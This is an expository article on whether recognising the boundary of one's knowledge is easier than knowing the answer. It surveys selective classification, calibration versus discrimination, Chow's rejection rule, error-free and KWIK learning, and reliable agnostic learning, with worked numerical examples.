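# Is recognising the boundary of one's knowledge easier than knowing the answer?

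## What it means to recognise the limit of one's knowledge

Any system that answers questions, whether a person, an image classifier or a chatbot, gets some of them wrong. It can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Abstaining at the right moments requires self-assessment, which is an estimate, in any form, of whether the system's own answer is or would be right. A system's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. Statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists have studied how well a system can find that line, and their work bears on whether finding it is easier than knowing the answers.

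The question has become pressing because language models, programs that write by predicting text one piece at a time, produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements presented as fact. A model that could tell exactly which questions it can answer, and declined the rest, would not need to hallucinate, however little it knew. If recognising that boundary is as hard as knowing the answers, only more knowledge will reduce hallucinations.

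Recognising the limit of one's knowledge is sometimes easier than knowing the answer. Someone who cannot name the capital of Burkina Faso usually notices at once, without having to learn it first. But finding a subtle mistake in a long proof one has just written may take as much mathematics as writing a correct proof. On true-or-false questions, recognising every error amounts to knowing every answer, because a system that could tell for certain which of its answers were wrong could reverse them and get everything right. This does not hold for open-ended questions, where learning that "Bamako" is the wrong capital still leaves many cities to choose from.

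### Abstention at a stated coverage

A system that always abstains never errs, so a low number of errors is no evidence of self-knowledge. One has to ask how many questions the system answered. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the usual definitions. A selective predictor is a pair (f, g), in which f produces an answer to the question x, and g decides whether to give it: g(x) = 1 means answer, g(x) = 0 means "don't know". Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those questions alone:

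coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over questions, y is the true answer, and ℓ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For a system that always abstains, the second formula divides zero by zero, so its selective risk is undefined rather than zero.

In practice, g usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and, if the score is informative, lets in more errors. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which describes the trade-off that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) made central to the subject in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A user must then choose a point on the curve. If the user can assign penalties to errors and abstentions, Chow's rule of 1957 gives the best policy for known probabilities. If penalties are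 hard to specify, as with a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, the user can instead fix a tolerable risk and maximise coverage within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this formulation with the penalty-based one.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If calibration is perfect, three quarters of the answers given with 75% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing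 gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Psychologists draw the same distinction for people and call the two properties metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*).

Suppose a model answers 100 open-ended questions, gets 40 right, and assigns 40% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of its answers are correct. But its AUROC is 0.5, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the scores can't help decide which answers to withhold. If the model used them to choose 40 questions to answer, it could do no better than picking at random, and about 24 of the 40 answers would be wrong.

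Now suppose the model reports 90% confidence on the 40 right answers and 80% on the 60 wrong ones. These numbers are badly calibrated, but if the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 85%, it abstains on all 60 errors and on nothing else.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), mixes both qualities, and lower is better. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take it apart. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, lightly adapted, N answers fall into groups by their stated confidence. Group k has n_k answers, all with confidence P_k, and a fraction f_k of them is right; f̄ is the fraction right overall. Then

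Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − P_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f̄)²

uncertainty = f̄(1 − f̄)

Within a group, the average squared error is f_k(1 − f_k) + (f_k − P_k)². Averaged over the groups, the second term is reliability, which measures an error despite its name and should be near zero. The first term averages to the variation in outcomes left inside the groups. This equals the total variation, f̄(1 − f̄), called uncertainty, minus the variation between the groups, called resolution, which should be large. Uncertainty depends only on how many questions the model gets right, and in the example it is always 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

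| Confidence reported | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC | Selective risk at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 70% on one half (35 of 50 right), 10% on the other (5 of 50 right) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 30% |
| 90% on right answers, 80% on wrong ones | 0.388 | 0.24 | 0.388 | 1 | 0% |

The model in the last row has the worst Brier score of the three, but it is the only one that can avoid every error and still answer 40 questions. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary stock-market forecasters. One is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. The other is right 40% of the time but reports higher confidence whenever it is right. An investor who may decline to trade can avoid every loss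 by using the weaker forecaster, which is impossible with the stronger one. A weather service that has to publish a probability every day would want calibration instead.

The two defects also need different repairs. With a record of past results, anyone can relabel the last row's "90%" as 100% and its "80%" as 0%, and the Brier score falls to zero. Relabelling can't help the model that reports 40% on everything, which needs new information about which answers are right. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution. According to a 2025 argument, calibration also takes little computation.

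Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, however, that unlike discrimination, resolution ignores direction. A model that gives 0% confidence to every right answer and 100% to every wrong one still gets full resolution, although its AUROC is 0. The split also becomes uninformative when every answer has its own confidence value, since each group then holds a single answer, so analysts usually sort the values into bins first.

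A model's knowledge limits what self-assessment can achieve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the best possible curve of accuracy on answered questions against coverage for a model with overall accuracy a. Accuracy is 1 up to coverage a, and a divided by coverage beyond that point. With 40 right answers in 100, even flawless self-assessment leaves a selective risk of 20% at half coverage and 50% at 80% coverage. Better self-assessment moves a model towards this curve, but raising the curve requires more right answers.

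That is also why a single summary number can mislead. The area under the risk-coverage curve shrinks when a model's self-assessment improves, but also when the model gets more questions right. In an example from Galil and colleagues, two models that cannot rank their answers at all, with accuracies of 20% and 80%, have areas of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively.

### Before the answer and after it

A system can assess its own knowledge before or after it answers. Before answering, it has only the question and must judge whether it knows the answer. Once it has a candidate answer, it can judge whether that answer is right. Psychologists distinguish judgements made before, during and after a task (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognition in LLMs*). For language models, a common form of the later judgement is p(true). The model produces an answer and is then asked in a second query whether that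 answer is true. The probability it gives to "true" rather than "false" serves as the confidence.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model answers a question correctly in seven tries out of ten, the best estimate before any try is a 70% chance of success, whether that try turns out right or wrong. An estimate made after the answer is produced can distinguish the right tries from the wrong ones. If the model always gives the same answer, the question already determines that answer, so waiting for it only makes the estimate easier to compute. That advantage can still be large, since multiplying two proposed factors is far quicker than finding them. However, a judgement made beforehand avoids computing an answer that the system would discard.

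Researchers can read either judgement from the words a language model writes ("I'm 70% sure"), the probabilities it assigns to possible words, or its hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at a given layer and position in the text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to use these numbers to predict properties such as whether the model's answer will be correct, even when the model's words don't reflect them.

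### Three ways of not knowing

Some questions have answers that nobody can know, such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died. Others have answers that people know but the model was never taught, such as the score of a match played after its training text ended. In a third case, the model consistently gives the same false answer, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, perhaps because its training text often repeated the claim. A model should abstain in all three cases, but the clues it could use differ.

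When nobody can know the answer, this is often clear from the question itself, and the right response is the same for every system. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats answerability as depending on the question alone, and confidence as depending on the question and answer together. (It also counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention, but those depend on values rather than knowledge.) When the model was never taught the answer, the only clues are signs of missing knowledge, such as an unfamiliar name or answers that vary from one try to the next. When the model has a false belief, these clues are misleading, because the topic is familiar and the answers agree. A high AUROC on one set of questions may therefore not carry over to a set with a different mix of these three cases.

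The literature on knowledge boundaries covers this last case poorly. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates what no human knows from what a specific model doesn't know, and explicitly leaves "unknown unknowns" undefined. Under its formal test, a model lacks a fact if it gives the right answer a low probability under every phrasing of the question. This test doesn't distinguish a model with no idea of the answer from one with a firm false belief.

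A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and fail in another. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as inside the boundary if at least one wording gets the right answer. That is a sensible definition of what a model has stored, but a user who asks once, in the wrong wording, still gets an error. Abstention should therefore depend on whether the model can answer the question as asked.

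### Easier in what resource

A rule with no self-knowledge can make self-assessment look easier than answering. In the example of 100 questions, the model answers only 40 correctly, so a rule that marks every answer "wrong" is right 60 times. Raw success rates on the two tasks are therefore not comparable. Anyone who claims that one task is easier has to specify a standard of performance for each and the resource that the easier task saves. Four resources matter here, and which task is easier may depend on the resource.

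Recognising the limit of one's knowledge could be easier than knowing the answer in the sense that it takes fewer examples to learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to be taught each one. But the set of birthdays it knows might well follow a pattern, such as including famous people and excluding obscure ones, and a few hundred answers marked right or wrong could be enough to learn it. Recognising the limit could also take a smaller network, with fewer adjustable numbers, because a rule of thumb about fame takes much less room to store than a million separate facts. Both arguments fail if the boundary between what the model knows and doesn't know is as irregular as the facts themselves.

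Computation means the number of steps taken, either in training or when answering. A task can require little data but a lot of computation if a modest number of examples determines the best rule but no fast method can find it. Checking an answer can take far fewer steps than finding it, as when someone checks a number's factors by multiplying them. This advantage is not guaranteed for a question like where Caesar was born, because there is no calculation to repeat and the only check is to consult the same memory again.

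The last resource is the training signal, the feedback a model learns from. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. That text contains a great many answers, but no record of which answers this particular model will get wrong. Developers can supply that record during post-training, the later stage in which they use examples or rewards to shape how the model responds. They ask the model questions and mark its answers. A mark of right or wrong holds less information than the answer itself, which suggests that recognising the limit takes less learning than knowing the answer. But marking requires the correct answer or some other means of checking, and the marks go out of date as the model learns.

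## Optimal and error-free abstention, 1957 to 2010

The mathematical theory of abstention began with machines that read print. Worn type and electrical noise can make a character ambiguous, and passing it to a clerk may do less harm than guessing. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical decision with a preassigned loss for each outcome. Chow's machine computes how probable the observed image would be under each possible character. It has one channel for each character and another for rejection, and a comparison network selects among them.

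### Chow's rule

Let a right answer cost nothing, an error cost 1, and an abstention cost d, somewhere between 0 and 1. After seeing the input x, the machine has a probability p_k(x) for each possible answer k. If it answers k, it is wrong with probability 1 − p_k(x), so that is also the expected cost of the answer. The most probable answer is therefore the cheapest. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth is. Comparing the two costs gives Chow's rule:

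give the most probable answer if max_k p_k(x) ≥ 1 − d, and abstain otherwise.

The rule picks the action with the lowest expected penalty for each input, so no other policy can have a lower average penalty. If the penalty for an error is five times the penalty for an abstention, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%. A smudged letter that is an O with probability 60%, a Q with 30% and a C with 10% then goes to the clerk. On a yes/no question, the more probable answer has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining is pointless if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error. Some recent proposals put such penalties into a language model's prompt.

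An ideal reasoner needs little extra computation to abstain in this way. It has already computed the probabilities in order to answer, so it only has to compare the largest with a fixed number, without further examples or a second model. Strictly, though, it could answer knowing only which probability is largest, and it needs the value of that probability to abstain. A machine that scores every character by multiplying how common it is by how well it explains the image can get this value by dividing the winning score by the sum of all the scores, which is a trivial calculation for a few dozen characters.

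The machine can also predict its own error rate from the same probabilities. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate follows from the reject function, which gives the share of inputs rejected at each threshold. If lowering the threshold from 80% to 79% raises coverage by two percentage points, the newly answered questions each have a 20% to 21% chance of error, so they add about 0.41 points of error. Adding up all such slices gives the total error rate without marking any answers. For example, if the chance that the best answer is wrong is spread evenly between 0 and 50%, a machine that answers everything errs on 25% of the questions. With d = 0.2, it answers 40% of them and errs on 10% of those.

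Chow also considered how to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. This goal suits an office whose clerks can read only so many rejected characters a day. The solution has the same form, in that the machine rejects the characters it is least likely to identify correctly, up to the number the clerks can read.

All of this depends on having the right probabilities, so abstaining well is only as easy for a real system as estimating them well. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. If a machine reports 90% for Qs when the true probability is 70%, but is accurate about every other letter, a common threshold of 80% accepts Qs that it should reject. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which fixes this problem,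 and reported better results on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds can't help if the machine overestimates the probability of some Qs and underestimates it for others, because it then ranks the Qs in the wrong order.

### When recognising an error gives the answer

Chow's machine can mark an answer as uncertain without determining that it is wrong. A perfect checker would be much more powerful, because it could always tell whether a proposed answer is right.

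On yes/no questions, recognising every error amounts to knowing every answer, and the equivalence extends to imperfect checkers. If a checker misjudges 5% of a system's answers, reversing every answer it rejects leaves exactly 5% of the answers wrong. A checker that is right more often than the system can therefore be used to improve it. A system that already makes the best use of its information can't become more accurate by using a checker with the same information, because each of its answers is at least 50% likely to be right and the best verdict on every one is "right". Confidence is still useful to such a system because, under Chow's rule, it can abstain when its answer is 55% likely to be right and respond when its answer is 95% likely to be right, even though both answers deserve the same verdict.

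Given K candidate answers, one of them right, anyone with a perfect checker can find the right one in at most K checks. The search requires no further data or knowledge of the subject, but it can require a lot of computation. A password of ten lower-case letters has about 141 trillion candidates, and trying them all at a million checks per second takes four and a half years.

Search also magnifies a checker's mistakes. A checker that always accepts the right answer and accepts each wrong one with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, is at least 99% reliable on any single proposal. But someone who uses it to go through 1,000 candidates in random order and stops at the first one accepted will find the right answer only about 10% of the time, because the checker usually accepts a wrong one earlier. A system can thus be very good at judging its own answers to open-ended questions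 and still be unable to use that skill to find the right ones.

Saying "I don't know" doesn't require a checker. A person asked to call 100 tosses of a fair coin can justifiably abstain on every one without any idea which calls would have been wrong. About half would have been right, so reversing them all would gain nothing. The person who abstains is saying that the evidence doesn't settle the question, which is often clear even when the answer isn't. Abstention also allows some waste that checking doesn't, because a system that declines questions it would have answered correctly loses only coverage.

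### Learners that may never err

Chow assumed the probabilities were known, but a learner has only examples. It can do without probabilities by answering only when the examples leave no doubt.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, added this idea to the standard theory of learning from examples, which Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1984. In Valiant's model, a learner receives random, correctly labelled examples. Within a reasonable running time, it must produce a rule that, with probability at least 1 − δ, errs on at most a share ε of new cases. Rivest and Sloan let the rule answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and called a learner reliable if its rule's "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. A learner whose rule always answers "I don't know" is reliable, so they also required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule answers "I don't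 know" on at most a share ε of cases. They called a learner that meets this second requirement useful.

Their method is to keep every candidate rule that fits the examples and to answer only when all of them agree. The list of candidates for a complicated concept can be too long to be practical, so they rely on a teacher who breaks the concept into small steps. To teach the American tax definition of a dependant, for example, the teacher first supplies examples of "my child or my parent", then of "under 19 or in college", and so on up to the full definition. Each step is a simple combination of earlier ones, which keeps its list of candidates short. The learner uses an example for a later step only if the surviving candidates for every earlier step agree on it. The finished program might abstain on an under-age great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors are all dead, and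 it could identify the step on which its candidates disagreed.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the same policy without the teacher and asked how many questions it can answer. It never errs as long as the true rule is among the candidates, since the true rule always fits the examples and any unanimous answer must therefore match it. They also proved that no other error-free policy can answer more questions. If two surviving rules give different answers to a question, either rule could be the true one given the examples, so any answer could be wrong.

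In a simple case, each question is a number between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if the number is at or above an unknown threshold. The learner sees 99 random numbers with their answers. Every threshold between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" fits these answers, so the learner abstains inside that gap and answers everywhere else. The 99 numbers cut the line into 100 gaps with an average width of 1%. The gap around the true threshold is wider, about 2% on average, because a wide gap is more likely to contain any given point. Coverage is therefore about 98%. A learner that always answers, and places its threshold in the middle of the gap, errs on about 0.5% of questions, so the abstaining learner abstains only about four times for each error it avoids.

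The price can be much higher. For a finite set of candidate rules F and m random examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |F| is the number of candidate rules. The classical guarantee for a learner that picks any rule fitting the examples and always answers is

error rate ≤ (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The first formula depends on the number of rules, but the second depends only on its logarithm. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the ordinary learner has an error rate below 1%, while the error-free learner is guaranteed to cover only 30% of questions. Doubling the number of rules to 2,000 removes the coverage guarantee but barely changes the error bound. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, apart from constant factors, no better coverage guarantee holds for every finite set of rules. Particular sets can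 allow far better coverage, as in the threshold example, which has infinitely many candidate rules.

At the other extreme, every possible assignment of "yes" and "no" to questions is a candidate rule. For any unseen question, some rule that fits the examples gives "yes" and another gives "no", so the error-free learner can answer only questions it has already seen. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are like this, and even an ordinary learner does no better than chance on unseen questions about them.

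Coverage can be zero even on a problem where an ordinary learner soon gets almost everything right. El-Yaniv and Wiener placed all the questions on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, like the shape ")(". A straight line between the arcs separates "yes" from "no", and the candidate rules are all straight lines. But for any unseen point on an arc, some line puts that point on the wrong side and still classifies all the examples correctly. The error-free learner must therefore abstain on every new question, even after a million examples.

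The two cases differ in how many of the examples matter. In the threshold problem, the two numbers at the ends of the gap exclude exactly the same rules as all 99. On the arcs, every example matters because dropping any one of them lets in a line that gets it wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the smallest subset that excludes the same rules as the full set the version space compression set, and bound coverage in terms of its size. If the questions come from a fixed mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds, this set grows slowly as examples are added, and coverage under straight-line rules approaches 100%.

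Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, sharpened this result, typically by a logarithmic factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of questions on which the error-free learner abstains is at most a constant times

(n̂ + log(1/δ)) / m,

where n̂ is the largest size that the compression set has reached so far. The largest value n̂ can ever take is a property of the candidate rules called the star number. It is the greatest number of questions for which some rule's answers can be changed one at a time, each change giving another candidate rule and leaving the other answers in the group alone. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for straight lines in the plane, as the arcs show.

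In the case of the arcs, the limit of what the learner knows takes more room to write down than the rule it is learning. The rule is a straight line, and its description stays the same length however many examples the learner has seen. The region where all the lines that fit the examples agree has a boundary made of many line segments, and their number can grow with the number of examples.

The learner can keep the examples instead of storing that boundary. For each new question, it can try to fit a rule to the examples with the question labelled "yes", then with it labelled "no", and abstain if both attempts succeed. For straight lines each attempt is fast, so self-assessment is practical, though it still takes more computation than applying a line already chosen.

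The guarantee against errors fails if the true rule is not among the candidates, because the surviving rules may then agree on a wrong answer. It also fails when the labels are noisy. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) extended the theory to these cases by aiming only to match the best candidate rule on the questions answered. Under certain conditions on the noise, the share of abstentions still shrinks as examples accumulate. But the method requires finding the candidate with the fewest errors on noisy data, which can be computationally hard, so they approximated it in practice.

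### Knowing what one knows, one question at a time

When examples are drawn at random, a learner is unlikely to face a long run of unhelpful ones. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption of randomness. In its KWIK framework, questions arrive one at a time in the worst possible order for the learner. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and after abstaining it sees the correct answer or a noisy observation of it. In the noise-free version a single error counts as failure, and the aim is to keep the total number of abstentions small.

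The framework came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and seeing the results. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly crosses a network and tries to find the path with the lowest cost. The cost of each link is an unknown weighted sum of three known features. After taking the middle path, which has a cost of 13, an agent that fits plausible weights to its observations may estimate the top path's cost at 14, when it is really 12, and never try it. A KWIK learner recognises that its observations don't determine the cost of one link on the top path, so it tries that path and finds that it is better. The learner can avoid errors in this problem by saying "I don't know" at most three times, because each time it gets an equation independent of the earlier ones, and three such equations determine all three weights.

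A general method for any finite set of rules is to answer when all the remaining rules agree and abstain otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so a set of |F| rules requires at most |F| − 1 abstentions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is present without the peacemaker. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times, compared with 1,024 for a learner that memorises the outcome for every possible group of guests.

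A learner that may err can do better still by following the majority of the surviving rules. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so in the bar example it makes at most six mistakes and never abstains. Any KWIK learner becomes one that always answers if it guesses wherever it would have abstained. It then makes no more mistakes than it would have made abstentions, so by this count never erring is at least as hard as always answering.

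Recognising the boundary of one's knowledge can be vastly harder than knowing the answer. In one example, exactly one of N items is marked, and a learner is repeatedly asked whether a given item is the marked one. A learner that always says "no" errs only once, when the marked item comes up, and from then on knows every answer. If a learner that may never err is asked about N − 1 different unmarked items in turn, it must abstain every time, because before each question at least two items remain unseen and any of them could be the marked one. It can then identify the last item by elimination. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives this example for strings of n binary digits, where N = 2ⁿ. With 30 digits, avoiding the single mistake can take more than a billion abstentions.

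The error-free learner also needs more memory. To stay within N − 1 abstentions, it must remember every item it has asked about, while the other learner needs to remember only the marked one.

The gap also appears beyond this one contrived problem. Li and colleagues point to rules that require several yes/no features to be present together. With n features, a learner that says "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but an error-free learner may need to abstain a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with on the order of a million abstentions. The gap is smaller, but remains, when questions are chosen at random. After 1,000 random questions about 1,000 equally likely items, about 37% of the items are still unseen. Unless the marked item has already turned up, the error-free learner must abstain on all the unseen items, while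 a learner that always says "no" is wrong on only 0.1% of questions.

Sayedi and colleagues reply that permitting very few mistakes avoids most of the abstentions. With one mistake allowed, the learner answers with the majority of the surviving rules if fewer than √|F| of them are in the minority. Otherwise it abstains, and the correct answer then eliminates at least √|F| rules, which can happen at most √|F| times. If it makes a mistake, fewer than √|F| rules survive, and it can finish without further errors by abstaining whenever they disagree. The learner abstains at most 2√|F| times in total, and adjusting the cut-off along the way reduces this limit to about √(2|F|). With k mistakes allowed, a version of the same method needs at most (k + 1)|F|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. For a million candidate rules, the guarantees are as follows.

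| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 (about 1,414 with the adjusted cut-off) |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare this with the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to test one floor at a time, but someone with two can skip floors with the first egg and needs only about 14 drops for a 100-floor building. The first mistake, like the first broken egg, provides a great deal of information.

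A learner that must be certain before it answers can thus abstain far more often than one allowed to guess would err. The ban on errors causes these abstentions, not any difficulty in self-assessment, since the learner in the marked-item problem can always tell exactly what it knows and what it doesn't. Later theory therefore allows learners a small error rate, and Chow's rule already shows how many abstentions that can avoid. Suppose a million items are equally likely to be the marked one, and an error counts as much as 100 abstentions. A learner following Chow's rule answers "no" to every new item until fewer than 100 remain unseen. It will almost certainly make one error and never abstain, for a total penalty equal to 100 abstentions. The error-free learner, asked about the items in random order, abstains about 500,000 times on average.

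## Whether abstaining makes learning computationally easier, 2009 to 2026

A learner that may never err needs noise-free labels and a true rule among its candidates. Real data rarely offer both. The training labels of an email filter contain mistakes, and no short rule identifies all spam. In agnostic learning, the standard model of this situation, the learner only has to do about as well as the best rule in a given class C. With probability at least 1 − δ, its rule h must satisfy

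error(h) ≤ min error(c) + ε,

where the minimum is over all rules c in C. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) developed the model in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* to avoid nearly all assumptions about where the labels come from.

A halfspace is a rule that answers "yes" when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. A computer can learn one quickly by linear programming if the labels are clean, but with arbitrary noise and arbitrary inputs, even doing slightly better than guessing appears intractable. A learner that may abstain could decline to answer the noisy cases, and perhaps avoid some of the computation too.

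### Reliable learning

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour made this idea precise in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, first published in 2009. One of their examples is a spam filter, for which discarding a genuine email (a false positive) is far worse than letting spam through (a false negative). Let false₊(h) be the share of all cases in which h answers "yes" but the label is "no", and false₋(h) the share in which h answers "no" but the label is "yes". A positive reliable learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule h with

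false₊(h) ≤ ε

false₋(h) ≤ min false₋(c) + ε,

where the minimum is only over rules c in C that have no false positives at all. Negative reliable learning swaps the two kinds of error.

Fully reliable learning adds the option to abstain. The learner is compared with pairs of rules from C, where c₊ has no false positives and c₋ has no false negatives. A pair gives the shared answer when its rules agree and outputs "?" when they don't. It never errs, because a "yes" from c₊ and a "no" from c₋ are always correct. The learner must err on at most a share ε of cases, and its abstention rate can exceed that of the pair that abstains least by at most ε.

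Allowing an error rate of up to ε removes the worst difficulty of the error-free models. In the marked-item problem, with 1,000 equally likely items and ε = 1%, a fully reliable learner can answer "no" every time.

Kalai and colleagues proved that reliable learning is never much harder than agnostic learning. Their method turns an agnostic learner into a positive reliable one by corrupting the "yes" labels. Before training, it keeps each "yes" label with probability 1/2 + ε/4 and otherwise changes it to "no". It leaves the "no" labels alone. With ε = 10%, about 47.5% of the "yes" labels change. Where the label was originally "yes", both answers are now almost equally likely to match the new label, so a false negative adds only ε/2 to the measured error. A false positive still adds 1, which makes it 20 times as costly. For every rule h,

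measured error = false₊(h) + (ε/2) · false₋(h) + a constant that is the same for all rules.

Let m be the lowest false-negative rate of any rule in C without false positives. An agnostic learner run to accuracy ε²/2 returns a rule h with

false₊(h) + (ε/2) · false₋(h) ≤ (ε/2)(m + ε).

Both terms on the left are nonnegative, so false₋(h) is at most m + ε, and false₊(h) is at most (ε/2)(m + ε), which is less than ε. Running this procedure and its mirror image, and answering only where the two resulting rules agree, gives a fully reliable learner. The method changes labels but not inputs, so it also works with an agnostic learner that can handle only one input distribution.

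Reliable learning is also at least as hard as learning from clean labels. If some rule in C fits the data perfectly, it can serve as both c₊ and c₋. The best pair then never abstains, so the learner has to answer nearly every question correctly.

If reliable learning takes less computation than agnostic learning, that must be because the learner competes only with error-free rules. Suppose random noise reverses 40% of the labels everywhere. An agnostic learner must still find the rule that matches the other 60%. A reliable learner can output "?" every time, because a pair of rules can avoid errors on such data only by always abstaining.

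### What one-sided approximation buys

In *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, Kanade and Thaler (2014) gave the first evidence that fully reliable learning can be easier than agnostic learning. They studied majority rules, which take a vote among a hidden subset of n yes/no features. Their algorithm learns these rules fully reliably in time 2^Õ(√n), meaning that the exponent grows no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors. They knew of no agnostic learning algorithm for these rules whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

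Both kinds of learner can work by fitting a polynomial to the data. A polynomial of degree k in n features has roughly n^k coefficients, which the computer finds by linear programming, so a low degree makes the algorithm fast. The standard method for agnostic learning needs a polynomial that is close to 1 wherever the rule answers "yes" and close to −1 wherever it answers "no". A positive one-sided approximation must also be close to −1 wherever the answer is "no", but it can take any value above about 1 where the answer is "yes".

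This freedom greatly reduces the degree. As a function of the vote's margin, a two-sided approximation to a majority has to be flat for every losing margin, jump within a single vote, and then be flat again, which takes a degree proportional to n. A one-sided approximation can keep rising after the jump. Chebyshev polynomials suit this because they stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and then climb steeply. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree k is at least 2 from 1 + 1/k² onwards. If the losing margins are scaled to fit the interval, the first winning margin lies about 2/n beyond its end, so a degree of about √n is enough. Kanade and Thaler take the fourth power of this polynomial, divide by 4 and subtract 1. The result lies between −1 and −0.75 for every losing margin and is at least 3 for every winning one.

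Their learner looks for a polynomial that is close to −1 or lower on every "no" example and falls short of 1 by as little as possible on the "yes" examples. There is no penalty for exceeding 1 on a "yes" example. This works because the rule it is compared against has no false positives, so every "no" example lies outside the region where the polynomial is high. In agnostic learning, noise can put a "no" label deep in the "yes" region. If the polynomial equals 1,000 there, that one example incurs a very large penalty, so an agnostic learner of this kind needs the flat polynomial, which takes more computation.

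The comparison still appears to stand in late 2026, but it is between known algorithms, and nobody has proved that a fast agnostic learner for majorities is impossible. In 2010, Klivans and Sherstov ruled out only methods based on two-sided approximation. Two recent papers come close to such a learner. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026) gives an algorithm with an exponent of about √n for any combination of a fixed number of halfspaces, but it requires clean labels. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) allows noise, but uses a relaxed standard of success and restricts the distribution of inputs.

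The one-sided method also has limits. For a halfspace with whole-number weights whose absolute values add up to W, it needs a polynomial of degree about √W. Kanade and Thaler show that some halfspaces with very large weights need a degree proportional to n even for a one-sided approximation, so the method saves nothing on them.

### Halfspaces and the assumptions behind hardness

The evidence for a gap is stronger when the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in d dimensions. The best agnostic learner for halfspaces then takes time d^O(1/ε²), and several lower bounds suggest that little improvement is possible. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis, 2024) gives a much faster reliable learner. Its running time is at most d^O(log(1/α)) times a factor that doesn't depend on d, where α is the share of inputs on the smaller side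 of the best halfspace. If that halfspace splits the inputs evenly and ε is 1%, the exponent of d falls from something on the order of 10,000 to a constant.

The faster algorithm relies on the "no" labels being trustworthy. The halfspace that a positive reliable learner is compared with has no false positives, so every "no" example lies on its "no" side. Certain averages over these examples are therefore correlated with the direction of the halfspace. The algorithm uses these averages to restrict its search to a few dimensions and then improves its guess by a random walk.

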